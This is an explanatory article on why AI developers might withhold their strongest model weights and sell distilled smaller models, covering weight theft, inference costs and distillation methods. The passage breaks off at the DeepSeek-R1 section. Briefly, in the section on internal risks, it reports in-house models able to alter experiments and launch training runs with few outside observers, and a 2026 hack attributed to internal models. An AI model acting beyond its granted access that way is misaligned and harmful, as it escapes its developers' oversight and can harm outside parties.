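# Serving smaller AI models while keeping the strongest model weights internal

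## What it means to keep model weights internal

An AI developer can train a very large model, keep it for internal use even if it is the best model the company has, and offer customers a smaller model that learned from it. The smaller model costs less to run, and keeping the larger one internal puts it on fewer machines, which leaves a thief fewer places to steal it from.

For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at the two companies. They told her that both have unreleased models far more powerful than any available to the public, and that staff are arguing over whether to reserve future frontier models (the most capable of their time) for internal use. The sources are anonymous and the article gives no measurements, so it is better evidence that the debate is happening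 than of how powerful the models are.

### Weights, inference and replicas

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing nodes and the connections between them. Training feeds the network examples and repeatedly adjusts the strengths of the connections to improve the output. These strengths are numbers called weights. "Parameters" means much the same thing and is the usual word when people count them. A model with a trillion parameters takes up two terabytes of storage at two bytes per parameter.

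Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Three English words make about four tokens. Many large models use only some of their weights to produce each token, and engineers call these weights the active parameters. The number of active parameters strongly affects the cost of running a model, but a thief would still need the whole file of weights.

Running a trained model to produce output is called inference. It works the same way whether a customer asks for a travel itinerary or one of the developer's engineers asks for help with a bug. The hardware has to hold the model's weights during inference, and a very large model's weights may need to be split across several machines. Each complete running copy of the model, called a replica, is another place where the full set of weights exists. A service with many customers needs many replicas, while a model used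 only by staff usually needs fewer.

### Why a thief would rather have the weights

A spy may want to steal a commercial model, even though anyone with an account can use it, because account holders must use it on the developer's terms. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes the usual conditions: the developer meters and logs access, trains the model to refuse harmful requests, and adds content filters. The developer can also close the account or withdraw the model.

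None of this binds someone who holds a copy of the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, found that such a person needs only computing power for inference and the model's architecture, meaning the structure of the network before training begins. The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights. RAND put the cost of inference at under half a cent per thousand tokens, and gave a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. At that rate, the price of training GPT-4 once would buy more than fifteen trillion tokens of output. These prices are old, but the gap is so wide that running a stolen model would still cost far less than training one even if either figure were badly wrong. The thief also benefits from the data and research that went into the model without paying for them.

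Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that access to a model's weights can reveal some of the algorithmic innovations behind it, which a competitor could then build into its own models.

A developer that loses control of its model weights cannot regain it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, explains that once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall the model, its safeguards are easier to remove, and people can run it without monitoring. The same is true of stolen weights. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

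A thief who takes the weights gets only part of a commercial product such as ChatGPT, which also has web access, filters and other software around its models. The stolen copy stays as it was when it was taken, while the developer goes on to the next model. Weights are also easier to guard than most secrets. Frontier models take up terabytes, which makes unauthorised copying easier to notice, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a company can gather its weights on secured servers. It cannot do the same with know-how, which spreads through documents, conversations and people's heads. Limiting the number of machines that hold the weights would achieve little if weights leaked as easily as ideas do.

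### Stealing weights and imitating outputs

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, which is usually larger and more capable. Developers distill their own models, and outsiders can distill without permission any model they can use as customers.

Unauthorised distillation is called adversarial distillation. News coverage sometimes calls it theft, but it differs from weight theft, which gives the thief the teacher model itself. The imitator never obtains the teacher's weights and instead uses computing power to train their own model on the teacher's answers. The resulting model has different weights and resembles the teacher only to the extent that those answers transferred its abilities.

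Imitating a model can still take little data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from state-of-the-art ones. Fine-tuning starts from an existing model, so this does not show that 1,000 examples are enough to transfer everything the imitated model can do. The report also says that distillation cannot directly push past the best existing model, because it needs a teacher model to learn from, but that it can speed the spread of advanced capabilities even when the teacher's weights are secret.

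A developer that withholds its strongest model blocks direct copying better than indirect copying. Outsiders cannot query a teacher model that has no public interface, but they can send as many queries as they can pay for to the student model trained from it.

### Four arrangements that look alike

In all the arrangements below, the developer or its cloud host runs the model, and customers send requests without receiving the weights. The arrangements differ in whose requests the replicas answer. In the strict sense, a model's weights stay internal as long as every replica serves only the developer's own staff and software.

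| Arrangement | Who can use the strongest model | Are its weights internal? | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld teacher: the student is on sale, the teacher never is | The developer | Yes | The teacher's whole working life |
| Release lag: the developer uses a finished model first and sells it later | The developer, then customers | Yes, at first | Weeks or months |
| Restricted release: vetted organisations get access | The developer and the chosen outsiders | Only in part: the weights stay with the developer or its host, but some replicas serve outsiders | In the strict sense, until the first outsider gets access |
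| Full product family: large and small models are all on sale | Any customer | No | Not at all, once the largest is on sale |

Selling a full product family is different from selling a small model while withholding its larger teacher, though the two are easy to confuse because the company has a bigger model in both cases. OpenAI, for instance, sells its flagship models as well as mini and nano models, which it has described as smaller and faster variants of the flagships. The small models may save customers money, but they do not keep the strongest weights off the machines that serve the public.

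It is harder to tell whether a company is keeping a model internal to train smaller ones or just hasn't released it yet, and at a given time it may be impossible from outside. *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026), an article on the technology site Gizchina, covers a risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026. The article says that Anthropic has an internal model, "Model 2", that is better than its Claude Mythos 5 and that readers cannot use, but it also calls the model "upcoming". A company could later release such a model or keep using it only as an internal teacher, and only later events would show which.

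Release lags can also mean that the public never has the best model, even if every model is eventually released. If a developer finishes a stronger model every four months and uses each one internally for two months before selling it, its strongest weights are internal half the time. If the lag grows to four months, they are internal all the time, because a better model is ready internally on the day the previous one goes on sale. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release.

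Restricted release is hard to classify because it falls between the other cases. The outsiders may be few and strictly vetted, but people the developer does not employ can send instructions to some replicas and see outputs that they could in principle use to train a student model. Much the same difficulty applies to an idea Mills reports from the current debate, that frontier models would remain within the top companies and outsiders would benefit through products for business, science or mathematics. A company that sells only finished results, such as a proof or a drug candidate, keeps its weights internal, but if its product passes each customer's request to the strongest model, the company is in effect serving that model to the public.

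### Two definitions of internal deployment

Writers on AI governance call the use of a model inside the company that built it "internal deployment", but they disagree on what the phrase covers. Stix and colleagues define it as making an AI system "available for access and/or usage exclusively for the developing organization". Kwon and Casper use nearly the same wording. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), a chapter on European Union law, likewise describes a provider that uses a model only internally instead of releasing it.

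In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) count a model as internally deployed if its developer uses it for privileged tasks, even if the public can also use it. Privileged tasks are those that materially shape the company's AI research, development or operational infrastructure. They include generating training data, running evaluations and doing safety research.

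OpenAI's coding model Codex shows how much the choice of definition matters. OpenAI sells Codex to customers, and Charnock and colleagues note that its research team has also used Codex to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. Under the exclusive definition, a version of Codex stops counting as internally deployed once customers get it, even if the researchers keep using it for the same work. Under the privileged-task definition, it counts both before and after release. An official who used the exclusive definition to measure how far a company relies on AI to build AI would get far too low a figure. The privileged-task definition would include too many models if the official wanted to know which ones only the developer has been able to examine.

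Stix and colleagues define a "system" to include things like prompts and the databases from which the model retrieves information, as well as the weights. By that definition, the weights of a publicly sold model could form a separate, exclusively internal system once staff connect them to private code. Kwon and Casper seem to need a similar definition, since their opening example is Claude Code, a tool that Anthropic also sells. The distinction between systems does not matter for theft, because the weights are the same file in each.

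Charnock and colleagues accept that "unreleased models", their proposed term for models available only, or almost only, to their developer, carry risks of their own. Internal use and lack of outside access are worth naming separately. *Internal deployment* can mean any use of a model inside the company that developed it, whether or not outsiders can use it too. A *withheld model* can mean one that the developer uses internally and does not offer to outsiders at all.

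### How common it is, and whether it helps

How much the practice matters depends partly on how common it is, which is hard to tell from outside. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the public and policymakers know little about how developers build and use their most advanced models, and even less about models in internal use. Kwon and Casper explain that when a company sells a model, outsiders learn about it from customer complaints, researchers' tests and press coverage. An internal model generates none of these, so most of what outsiders learn about it comes from leaks or from the developer, which chooses when to disclose it.

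The second question is whether internal use creates its own risks. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills. A withheld model has no anonymous customers, but its developer still uses it. Companies often give researchers versions that comply with any request, and according to Kwon and Casper, an in-house model may also be able to change experimental code and launch training runs, which no customer's chatbot can do. The harm can also reach outsiders. Mills attributes the 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, to models that nobody outside their developer could use. Withholding the strongest model improves security with little downside beyond lost sales if these internal risks are small, but if they are large, the developer has kept that model where it has the most access and the fewest outside observers.

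## What it costs to serve a large model, and when withholding it pays

A developer that sells a small model and keeps the larger teacher internal gives up whatever customers would have paid for the teacher, but it saves on inference because a larger model needs more computation per token. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the developer saves and what else it could do with the chips.

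### The cost of one token

To produce a token, a chip multiplies each active parameter by an input and adds the result to a running total. That makes two operations per parameter, so a model with N active parameters needs about 2N operations per token. A model with 8 billion active parameters needs about 16 billion operations, and one with 400 billion needs about 800 billion.

The chip also has to read the weights from its memory before it can use them, and this often takes longer than the arithmetic. Developers run most models on graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many multiplications at once. Each second, Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre GPU, can at best perform about 10^15 operations and read 3.3 trillion bytes. At two bytes per parameter, the 8-billion-parameter model fills 16 billion bytes. The H100 needs nearly 5 milliseconds to read them, but only about 0.016 milliseconds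 to do the arithmetic for one token. If it served one customer at a time, its arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time.

Developers avoid this waste by batching: the GPU reads the weights once and uses them to produce the next token for many requests. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the time per token as whichever is longer, the reading or the arithmetic:

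time per token = max(pN / B, 2Nb / C)

Here p is the number of bytes per parameter, B the bytes the GPU can read per second, b the number of requests in the batch and C the operations the GPU can perform per second. Dividing the result by b gives the GPU time spent on each request. As long as reading the parameters takes longer than the arithmetic, adding requests to the batch takes almost no extra GPU time. The two times are equal when b = pC / 2B, which is about 300 requests on an H100 for a model of any size. Beyond that point, a bigger batch slows every request without saving money. At $2 per GPU-hour, the rent Erdil assumes, the 8-billion-parameter model would cost about $2.70 per million tokens with one request at a time and less than one cent with 300.

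Real services save less than this. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026), a paper on measuring inference costs, cites an experiment by Zhuang and colleagues in which going from 8 to 48 simultaneous requests cut the cost by a factor of 2.6. Perfect sharing would have cut it by a factor of six. Requests cannot share, for example, the stored record of each conversation, which the GPU also has to read and which grows with the conversation.

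A withheld model can cost more per token to run than it would if it were sold publicly, because staff alone may not send enough requests to fill the batches. The developer can reduce the difference by filling them with work that can wait, such as generating training data in bulk.

### Why a larger model is also slower

The time it takes to read the weights grows in proportion to N, and a developer can shorten it by splitting the weights across several GPUs that each read a share. The GPUs must combine their partial results before any can continue, typically four times in each layer of the network. Each exchange takes longer as more GPUs take part, so past a certain number, adding GPUs makes the model slower. A developer therefore cannot make a large model as fast as a small one on the same kind of hardware, however much it spends.

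In Erdil's simplified model, the minimum time per token grows roughly with the square root of the parameter count, so quadrupling the parameters about doubles the time. Measurements of Google's PaLM models fit this well. The best times were 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token for versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters.

Erdil also built a fuller model that includes network limits and estimated what a sensible compromise between speed and price would look like for several well-known models:

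| Model | Tokens per second for each user | Cost per million tokens | GPUs per replica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 107 | $0.27 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 61 | $1.31 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 61 | $4.53 | 100 |

Both Llama models come from Meta, and their names give their size in billions of parameters. The larger one costs almost five times as much per token and runs at just over half the speed. The GPT-4 row is less certain because it relies on outsiders' reports of the model's structure. It also assumes two bytes per parameter, while the Llama rows assume one.

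GPT-4 is reportedly a mixture-of-experts model, in which parts of the network are divided into blocks called experts and each token passes through only a few of them. This reduces the number of active parameters per token, and therefore the arithmetic. It reduces memory reads much less, because different requests in a batch use different experts. If each token uses one expert in eight, chosen at random, a batch of 32 requests will use about 99% of the experts, so the GPUs must read nearly all the weights. The cost per token is low only when many requests share those reads, which is another disadvantage for a large model with few users.

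### Why heavy use favours small models

Training costs about three times as much per token as inference. The model first processes the token, which takes 2N operations, and the training software then works out how to adjust each weight, which takes about 4N more. If a developer trains a model on D tokens and later serves T tokens with it, the operations over the model's lifetime come to:

lifetime compute = 6ND + 2NT

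Serving a model takes more total compute than training it once the number of tokens served (T) is more than three times the number of training tokens (D). A model trained on 10 trillion tokens reaches that point after serving 30 trillion.

A 2022 DeepMind paper, known as the Chinchilla paper after the model it introduced, considered only the cost of training. It looked for the best model a fixed training budget could produce, and the usual rule of thumb drawn from it is about 20 training tokens per parameter. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) added the cost of serving the model. It fixed the model's quality and the number of tokens to be served, then looked for the cheapest combination of model size and training data. A smaller model trained on more text can match a larger one trained on less, so the developer can spend more on training to save on every token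 served.

In one example, a developer wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter model and expects to serve 2 trillion tokens. Serving them would take 5.2 × 10^22 operations with that model and 2.8 × 10^22 with a 7-billion-parameter one. The smaller model needs extra training to match the larger one's quality, but the developer still saves 1.7 × 10^22 operations, or 17% of the total for training and serving. The saving rises to 28% for the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and 10 trillion served tokens.

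Counting operations understates how much money a smaller model saves, because GPUs use less of their capacity when generating text one token at a time than during training. Sardana and colleagues assume 1% for generation and 50% for training. For 2 trillion served tokens, a 70-billion-parameter model trained by the Chinchilla rule needs 1.3% more operations than the alternative with the fewest, but costs 36% more than the cheapest alternative. The 1% figure comes from small batches. Erdil's estimates for the Llama models imply well over 10%, so the cost gap would be smaller for a busy service.

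"Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal" also describes 47 models of up to 6 billion parameters, trained to test whether small models stop improving with more data. They kept improving, even at 10,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest model, but the gains from very long training were smaller than a formula fitted to ordinary training runs would predict. The savings calculated for extreme cases are therefore probably too high. Developers had already begun training small models for longer. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter.

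### When a distilled model repays its cost

None of this requires a teacher model, but a developer that already has a large model can also use it as one. Distillation trains a smaller student model to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) divides the compute this takes into training the student, running the teacher over the student's training text, and training the teacher if it doesn't exist yet.

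Suppose the teacher has 400 billion parameters and the student 50 billion, both with all parameters active, and the student trains on 10 trillion tokens that the teacher scores in full.

- Training the student takes 6 × 50 billion × 10 trillion, or 3 × 10^24 operations.
- Scoring the text with the teacher takes 2 × 400 billion × 10 trillion, or 8 × 10^24 operations.
- Each token served by the student instead of the teacher saves 2 × 350 billion, or 7 × 10^11 operations.

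The total compute required is 1.1 × 10^25 operations, and dividing it by the saving per token gives a break-even point of about 16 trillion served tokens. The total excludes the compute used to train the teacher, because the developer has already spent that whichever model it serves.

Most of the compute used to train the student goes to the teacher's scoring. If the teacher has L parameters, the student has S, and the teacher scores D tokens, the student breaks even after serving D × (3S + L) / (L − S) tokens. Here D is 10 trillion. A teacher only twice the student's size would raise the break-even point to 50 trillion tokens, and however large the teacher, it could not fall below 10 trillion. If the developer stores the scores and trains a second student of the same size on them, that student saves as much compute as its own training used after serving about 4 trillion tokens.

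The time to break even depends on demand. A service that produces 10 billion tokens a day would need more than four years to reach 16 trillion, and one that produces 100 billion a day would need a little over five months. The student breaks even sooner in money than in compute, because training and scoring use more of the GPUs' capacity than serving does. If training and scoring ran at 50% of capacity and serving at 10%, the student would break even in money after about 3 trillion tokens.

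The calculation also leaves out memory. At two bytes per parameter, the teacher's weights take up 800 gigabytes and need at least ten 80-gigabyte H100s, while the student's weights fit on two. This strengthens the case for serving the student, especially where demand is too low to keep ten GPUs busy.

Lost quality reduces the saving from serving the student. The student's tokens cost an eighth as much, but the saving disappears if it needs eight times as many tokens, or eight attempts, to finish a task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement claims that the company's flagship costs less per task because it needs fewer tokens and fewer retries. That is a sales claim, but the principle is sound. Some customers will also have tasks that the student cannot do at all, and the developer loses whatever they would have paid to use the teacher.

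A small model that imitates a large one well can make the large one cheaper to serve, as well as substitute for it. In speculative decoding, the small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them all in a single pass, keeping or replacing them by a rule that makes the output statistically the same as the large model's own. Erdil estimates that this roughly doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B at a similar cost per token.

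A developer could also train the small model directly instead of distilling it from a teacher. Busbridge and colleagues found that direct training always gives the better small model when the budget has to cover training the teacher as well. Distillation is more efficient only if the teacher already exists or has other uses, and only up to an amount of training that rises with the student's size. The study's models had at most 12.6 billion parameters, so applying the result to a 400-billion-parameter teacher is an extrapolation. Still, the result suggests that training a large model solely to produce one small one for sale wastes money. A developer that withholds its teacher has to justify the cost by distilling several students from it or using it internally.

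### Guessing model sizes from speed and price

Developers rarely publish the sizes of their commercial models, but outsiders can roughly estimate them from speed and cost. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (December 2024), Erdil, then at the research organisation Epoch AI, used this approach to argue that the best models had shrunk. He wrote that OpenAI's models had grown from 117 million parameters in GPT-1 to 175 billion in GPT-3 and 1.8 trillion in GPT-4. The later GPT-4o ran at 100 to 150 tokens per second and cost $10 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for GPT-4. Erdil used an Epoch model to estimate the speed and cost of serving scaled-down versions of GPT-4. He concluded that GPT-4o had about an eighth of GPT-4's parameters, or around 200 billion, and warned that he could easily be wrong by a factor of two. He put Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at about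 400 billion.

He thought both had probably learned from larger models, which would make them early examples of selling the student model, though he had no direct evidence. His other explanations included the surge in demand after ChatGPT, which made developers care more about serving costs, and the rise of reasoning models. Reasoning models generate many tokens that the user never sees, so cheap, fast tokens are worth more to their developers.

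Erdil expected the shrinking to end. He gave an 80% chance that most models of the next generation, due in early 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4, and a 60% chance that sizes would then grow by less than a factor of ten over three years. The first forecast is hard to check because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published the sizes of the models he had in mind. TecAdmin (2026), a technology site, lists Qwen4-Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba, at 2.4 trillion parameters in its roundup of November's releases. That is a third more than GPT-4, which fits both forecasts, but it is a single model from a developer he didn't discuss. Only 71 billion of its parameters are active, so it does about as much arithmetic per token as Llama 3 70B, and total size can therefore grow again without a matching rise in the cost of a token.

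Comparing one developer's prices gives another rough indication of what the strongest models cost to run. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists the company's most capable generally available model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. TecAdmin's roundup lists the small Claude Haiku 5.5 at $0.10 and $0.50 on shorter prompts, one-eightieth as much. The roundup shows a smaller gap at OpenAI, where GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 and $40 and GPT-6.2 Sol, the everyday model, costs $2 and $10.

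These price ratios are poor estimates of relative model size. Anthropic charges double for a fast mode of Fable 5.2 that runs up to 2.5 times as quickly, so the same model has two prices. Alibaba charges $4.50 per million output tokens for its 2.4-trillion-parameter model, less than half of what OpenAI charges for Sol. Competition also affects prices. The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance* attributes Opus 5's price, which is half of Fable 5's, to pressure from OpenAI and Chinese developers.

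Speed doesn't clearly indicate a model's size either. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Opus 5 generates 52.8 tokens per second, close to the speed of GPT-4 Turbo in 2024. That speed could come from a large model or from a smaller one run in big batches to save money.

### Scarce chips

The formulas treat computing power as available to buy whenever a developer needs more, but in 2026 the leading developers were short of it. Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*, published in April 2026, argues that the relevant cost is therefore opportunity cost, meaning the value of the best other use of the same chips. Because electricity costs little compared with the hardware, a company that has bought GPUs will run them all the time and has to decide whose work to run on them.

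Stratechery gives Microsoft as an example. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told investors that the company's cloud business, Azure, would have grown more than 40% if it had received all the GPUs that came online over two quarters. Microsoft instead gave priority to its own software products and researchers.

Stratechery applies the same reasoning to Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had just announced and limited to selected organisations, citing the danger of cyberattacks. Stratechery supports using the model to find software flaws, but points out that Anthropic was already short of computing power for its existing models. Wider access would have worsened the shortage, especially through subscriptions that don't charge by usage. The article adds that limited access makes the model harder for rivals to distill, which helps Anthropic keep its prices up. This is an outside analyst's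 reading of the company's incentives, and the article gives no figures on how Anthropic divides its chips.

In the break-even example, the same GPUs can produce eight student tokens in the time they take to produce one teacher token, by operation count. If GPUs are scarce and customers would buy every token, serving the teacher earns more only when its tokens sell for over eight times the student's price. OpenAI charges four times as much for Astra as for Sol. If Astra also cost eight times as much to run, each GPU serving it would bring in half as much revenue as one serving Sol. Anthropic charges eighty times as much for Fable as for Haiku, so the larger model would almost certainly earn more.

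A company that is short of chips has a reason to ration a model, but it can do so by raising the price as well as by refusing to sell. Withholding the model also doesn't free all of its chips, because the GPUs that run it for staff are unavailable to customers.

### The short life of a frontier model

The main financial argument against waiting is that a frontier model loses its value quickly. In a June 2026 essay quoted by Willison (2026), the AI policy writer Dean Ball claims that developers recover a significant fraction of a model's training cost in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. Ball was objecting to government limits on who could use the newest models, but a company that chooses to delay a release loses the same weeks of sales. If a model would lead the market for four months and its developer keeps it internal for the first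 two, the developer loses half of the most profitable period.

Ball also argues that the industry is building data centres on the assumption that it can sell to the whole world, and that nobody would spend $100 billion on them to serve a hundred approved companies. If he is right, withholding models to save scarce chips can only be temporary, because a company that stops selling its best models will find it harder to pay for more chips.

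In the quoted passage, he gives no figures for how much of the cost developers recover or how fast. Prices have moved in the direction he describes. Fable 5.2 sells for 20% less than Fable 5.1, and GPT-6.2 Astra for 20% less than GPT-6 Astra, although cheaper inference could explain some of the difference.

The argument is weaker if the student can compete with rival flagships, because the developer can then charge frontier prices without selling the teacher. Some cheaper models come close to their developer's best. According to TecAdmin, OpenAI claims that Sol scores within half a point of Astra on one coding benchmark at about a fifth of the cost. A single benchmark chosen by the seller doesn't show that customers would accept Sol for their hardest work, and OpenAI sells both models rather than withholding Astra.

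### Where cost and secrecy part

A developer has both economic and confidentiality reasons to withhold the teacher when chips are scarce, most customers want routine work, and the student does that work well enough to sell. The developer can then serve more people by moving chips from the teacher to the student, and it only has to protect the teacher replicas that staff use.

Selling the whole range is more profitable than withholding the strongest model when customers will pay a premium for it that exceeds its extra running cost. Customers can then decide which tasks justify the higher price. Spare chips also favor selling the strongest model, since idle GPUs earn nothing and even modest sales would add revenue.

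A harder problem is that the further the student falls behind the teacher, the more the teacher's weights are worth protecting, but the more revenue the developer gives up by withholding them. If the student nearly matches the teacher, the developer loses little by withholding the teacher, but the student's weights on its public servers are then almost as valuable to a thief as the teacher's.

A company interested only in cost may never have a stronger model to withhold, because it can train a small model directly on a great deal of text. A company that builds a large teacher model has to use it enough to justify the expense. The more of that use comes from internal work, the more replicas of the teacher the company has to run and protect.

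## How a smaller model learns from a larger one

A developer can distill a teacher model into a smaller student in several ways. The student can learn to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token, train on text the teacher wrote, or write its own text and learn from the teacher's score for each token. Someone who sees only the teacher's answers can use only the second method, so the choice of method affects secrecy as well as quality.

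### Matching the teacher's probabilities

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, built on earlier work by Rich Caruana and called their method distillation. Their softmax has an adjustable temperature, T:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

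Here z_i is the logit of token i and p_i is its probability. A temperature of 1 gives the model's normal probabilities, and a higher one makes them more even. The teacher and the student read the same text at the same temperature, and training adjusts the student to reduce this loss at each position:

loss = −T² Σ_i p_i ln q_i

The teacher's probabilities are p and the student's are q, and the loss is lowest when the two are equal. Raising the temperature to T weakens the training signal by a factor of about T², so the sum is multiplied by T² to compensate.

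Take a vocabulary of three tokens, the unfinished sentence "The cat sat on the", and some invented logits:

| Next token | Teacher's logit | Teacher, T = 1 | Teacher, T = 2 | Student's logit | Student, T = 1 | Student, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 5 | 87.6% | 69.0% | 3 | 78.7% | 57.6% |
| rug | 3 | 11.8% | 25.4% | 1 | 10.7% | 21.2% |
| moon | 0 | 0.6% | 5.7% | 1 | 10.7% | 21.2% |

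If the next word in the training text is "mat", ordinary training raises the student's logit for "mat" and lowers the other two equally. The teacher's probabilities also show that a cat is more likely to sit on a rug than on the moon, which the student can't learn from that one sentence. In distillation, the push on each logit is T times the teacher's probability minus the student's. At T = 1, the pushes are 0.089 upwards for "mat", 0.012 upwards for "rug" and 0.101 downwards for "moon". At T = 2, they are 0.227 upwards, 0.084 upwards and 0.311 downwards, so the push for "rug" is seven times as strong. The loss at T = 2 is 3.45, and it would fall to 3.07 if the student matched the teacher exactly.

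Hinton and colleagues tested distillation on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities, at a temperature of 20, it made 74. Some of that gain may have come from keeping the small network from memorising its training images, since it had none of the large one's protections against this. In a second test, on speech recognition, they distilled ten models into a single model the size of one of them. It kept more than 80% of the accuracy gained by averaging the ten models' predictions.

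Language models don't seem to need the higher temperature. Busbridge and colleagues got their best students at T = 1, and adding the actual next token to the training target made no clear difference. This may be because the next word of a text is usually much less certain than the digit in an image. A digit classifier nearly always puts almost all its probability on one answer, so the small probabilities need magnifying.

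This method requires the teacher's probabilities at every position, but nobody has to inspect its weights or inner layers. Whoever runs the teacher can compute these probabilities, but a customer gets them only if the service returns them, and most products return only the text. The student also needs the same vocabulary as the teacher, or the developer needs a way to convert between the two.

### Training on text the teacher wrote

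A simpler method is to send the teacher a large set of prompts, collect its answers, discard the bad ones, and train the student to predict each token of the remaining answers. The training is the same as if people had written the answers. This method needs only the teacher's outputs, and the two models can have different vocabularies.

Written text carries less information per token than probabilities do. In the example, the teacher would write "mat" about 88 times in 100 and "moon" about once in 170. The student would learn the same probabilities from these frequencies if it saw enough samples, but it usually sees a given passage only once or a few times. When a program can check the answers, as it can for many maths and coding problems, the developer can make up for some of this by asking the teacher several times and keeping only the correct attempts. The student then trains on better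 work than the teacher produces on average.

### Letting the student write

A student trained only on the teacher's text gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. In use, it continues from whatever it has written so far, and one bad step can take it into a passage unlike anything in its training data. On-policy distillation trains the student on its own writing:

1. The student receives a prompt and writes an answer.
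2. The teacher reads the answer and computes, at every position, the probabilities it would have given the next token.
3. The training software moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
4. The updated student writes new answers, and the cycle repeats.

If the student model writes that 12 times 12 is 124, a good teacher model gives the wrong digit a low probability. This corrects the student exactly where it went wrong, while a grade for the whole answer wouldn't show which step was wrong.

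*On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) tests distillation on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, using two copies of FLAN-T5 Large. The teacher, which had been fine-tuned on these problems, solved 20.5% of the test set, while the student, which had not, solved 14.4% before distillation. After distillation the student beat its teacher, and on-policy training gave the best result. The two models were the same size and weak by current standards, so the test doesn't show how much a far smaller student would gain.

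On-policy distillation needs the most access, because the teacher has to supply probabilities for text that the student wrote. The developer also can't store these probabilities and reuse them for a second student, since each student writes different text. An outsider who receives only text from the teacher could ask it to grade the student's answers, but a grade carries much less information than a probability for every token.

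### What determines the quality of the student

Earlier evidence conflicted on whether distillation produces better models than ordinary training. Several model families had improved with it, but Liu and colleagues reported in 2024 that it made their models worse. To find out when it helps, Busbridge and colleagues trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. They varied the student's size and data with a fixed teacher in some runs, and varied the teacher with a fixed student in others. They measured each model's loss on unseen text, where a lower loss means better predictions of the next token.

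The formula they fitted has this form:

student loss = L_T + G × (A / N^a + B / D^b)^c

L_T is the teacher's loss, N is the student's parameter count, D is the number of tokens the student trains on, and A, B, a, b and c are fitted constants. The part in brackets shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more tokens, which brings the student's loss closer to the teacher's. G reflects how hard the teacher is to imitate, and is larger for better teachers and for students that would do worse under ordinary training. The formula predicted the measured losses to within about 1%, including for models stronger than those used to fit it.

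The formula doesn't include the teacher's size. In the experiments, the teacher's size and training data affected the student only through the teacher's loss, so a small teacher trained for a long time was as useful as a larger one with the same loss. The small teacher also takes less compute to run over the student's training text.

A better teacher lowers L_T but raises G. At first the lower L_T matters more, and the student improves. Eventually the rise in G outweighs it, and a stronger teacher produces a worse student, an effect researchers call the capacity gap. In every case the study measured, a better teacher left the student's probabilities further from the teacher's. Busbridge and colleagues found that the gap depends on how well each model has learned, not just on their sizes, so a teacher barely larger than the student can still be too good for it.

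*Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) proposed that the student's size determines the best size for the teacher, which would save developers from training several teachers to compare. In its experiments, the students were made by pruning the teacher, or removing some of its weights. Busbridge and colleagues treat proportional growth of the two sizes as a special case that holds when every teacher trains on the usual amount of text for its size.

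A company that keeps its strongest model internal as a teacher may find that the model works well for a mid-sized student but poorly for the smallest model in the range, because the capacity gap is wider. The company could distill in stages, using the mid-sized model to teach the small one, but it would then benefit less directly from the weights it is protecting.

Distillation eventually loses its advantage over ordinary training, even if the teacher's compute isn't counted. With enough text or compute, a model trained the ordinary way is limited only by its size, while a distilled student is also limited by its teacher. When the compute budget also had to cover training and running the teacher, the best teacher was only slightly larger than the student.

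All these results concern next-token prediction during initial training. Fine-tuning a finished model on a teacher's worked solutions is a different use of distillation, and the formula doesn't predict how well it works.

### The DeepSeek-R1 students

The Chinese company DeepSeek documented a case of this kind in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out long intermediate working before it answers. DeepSeek built it from a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, largely through reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for solving problems correctly.

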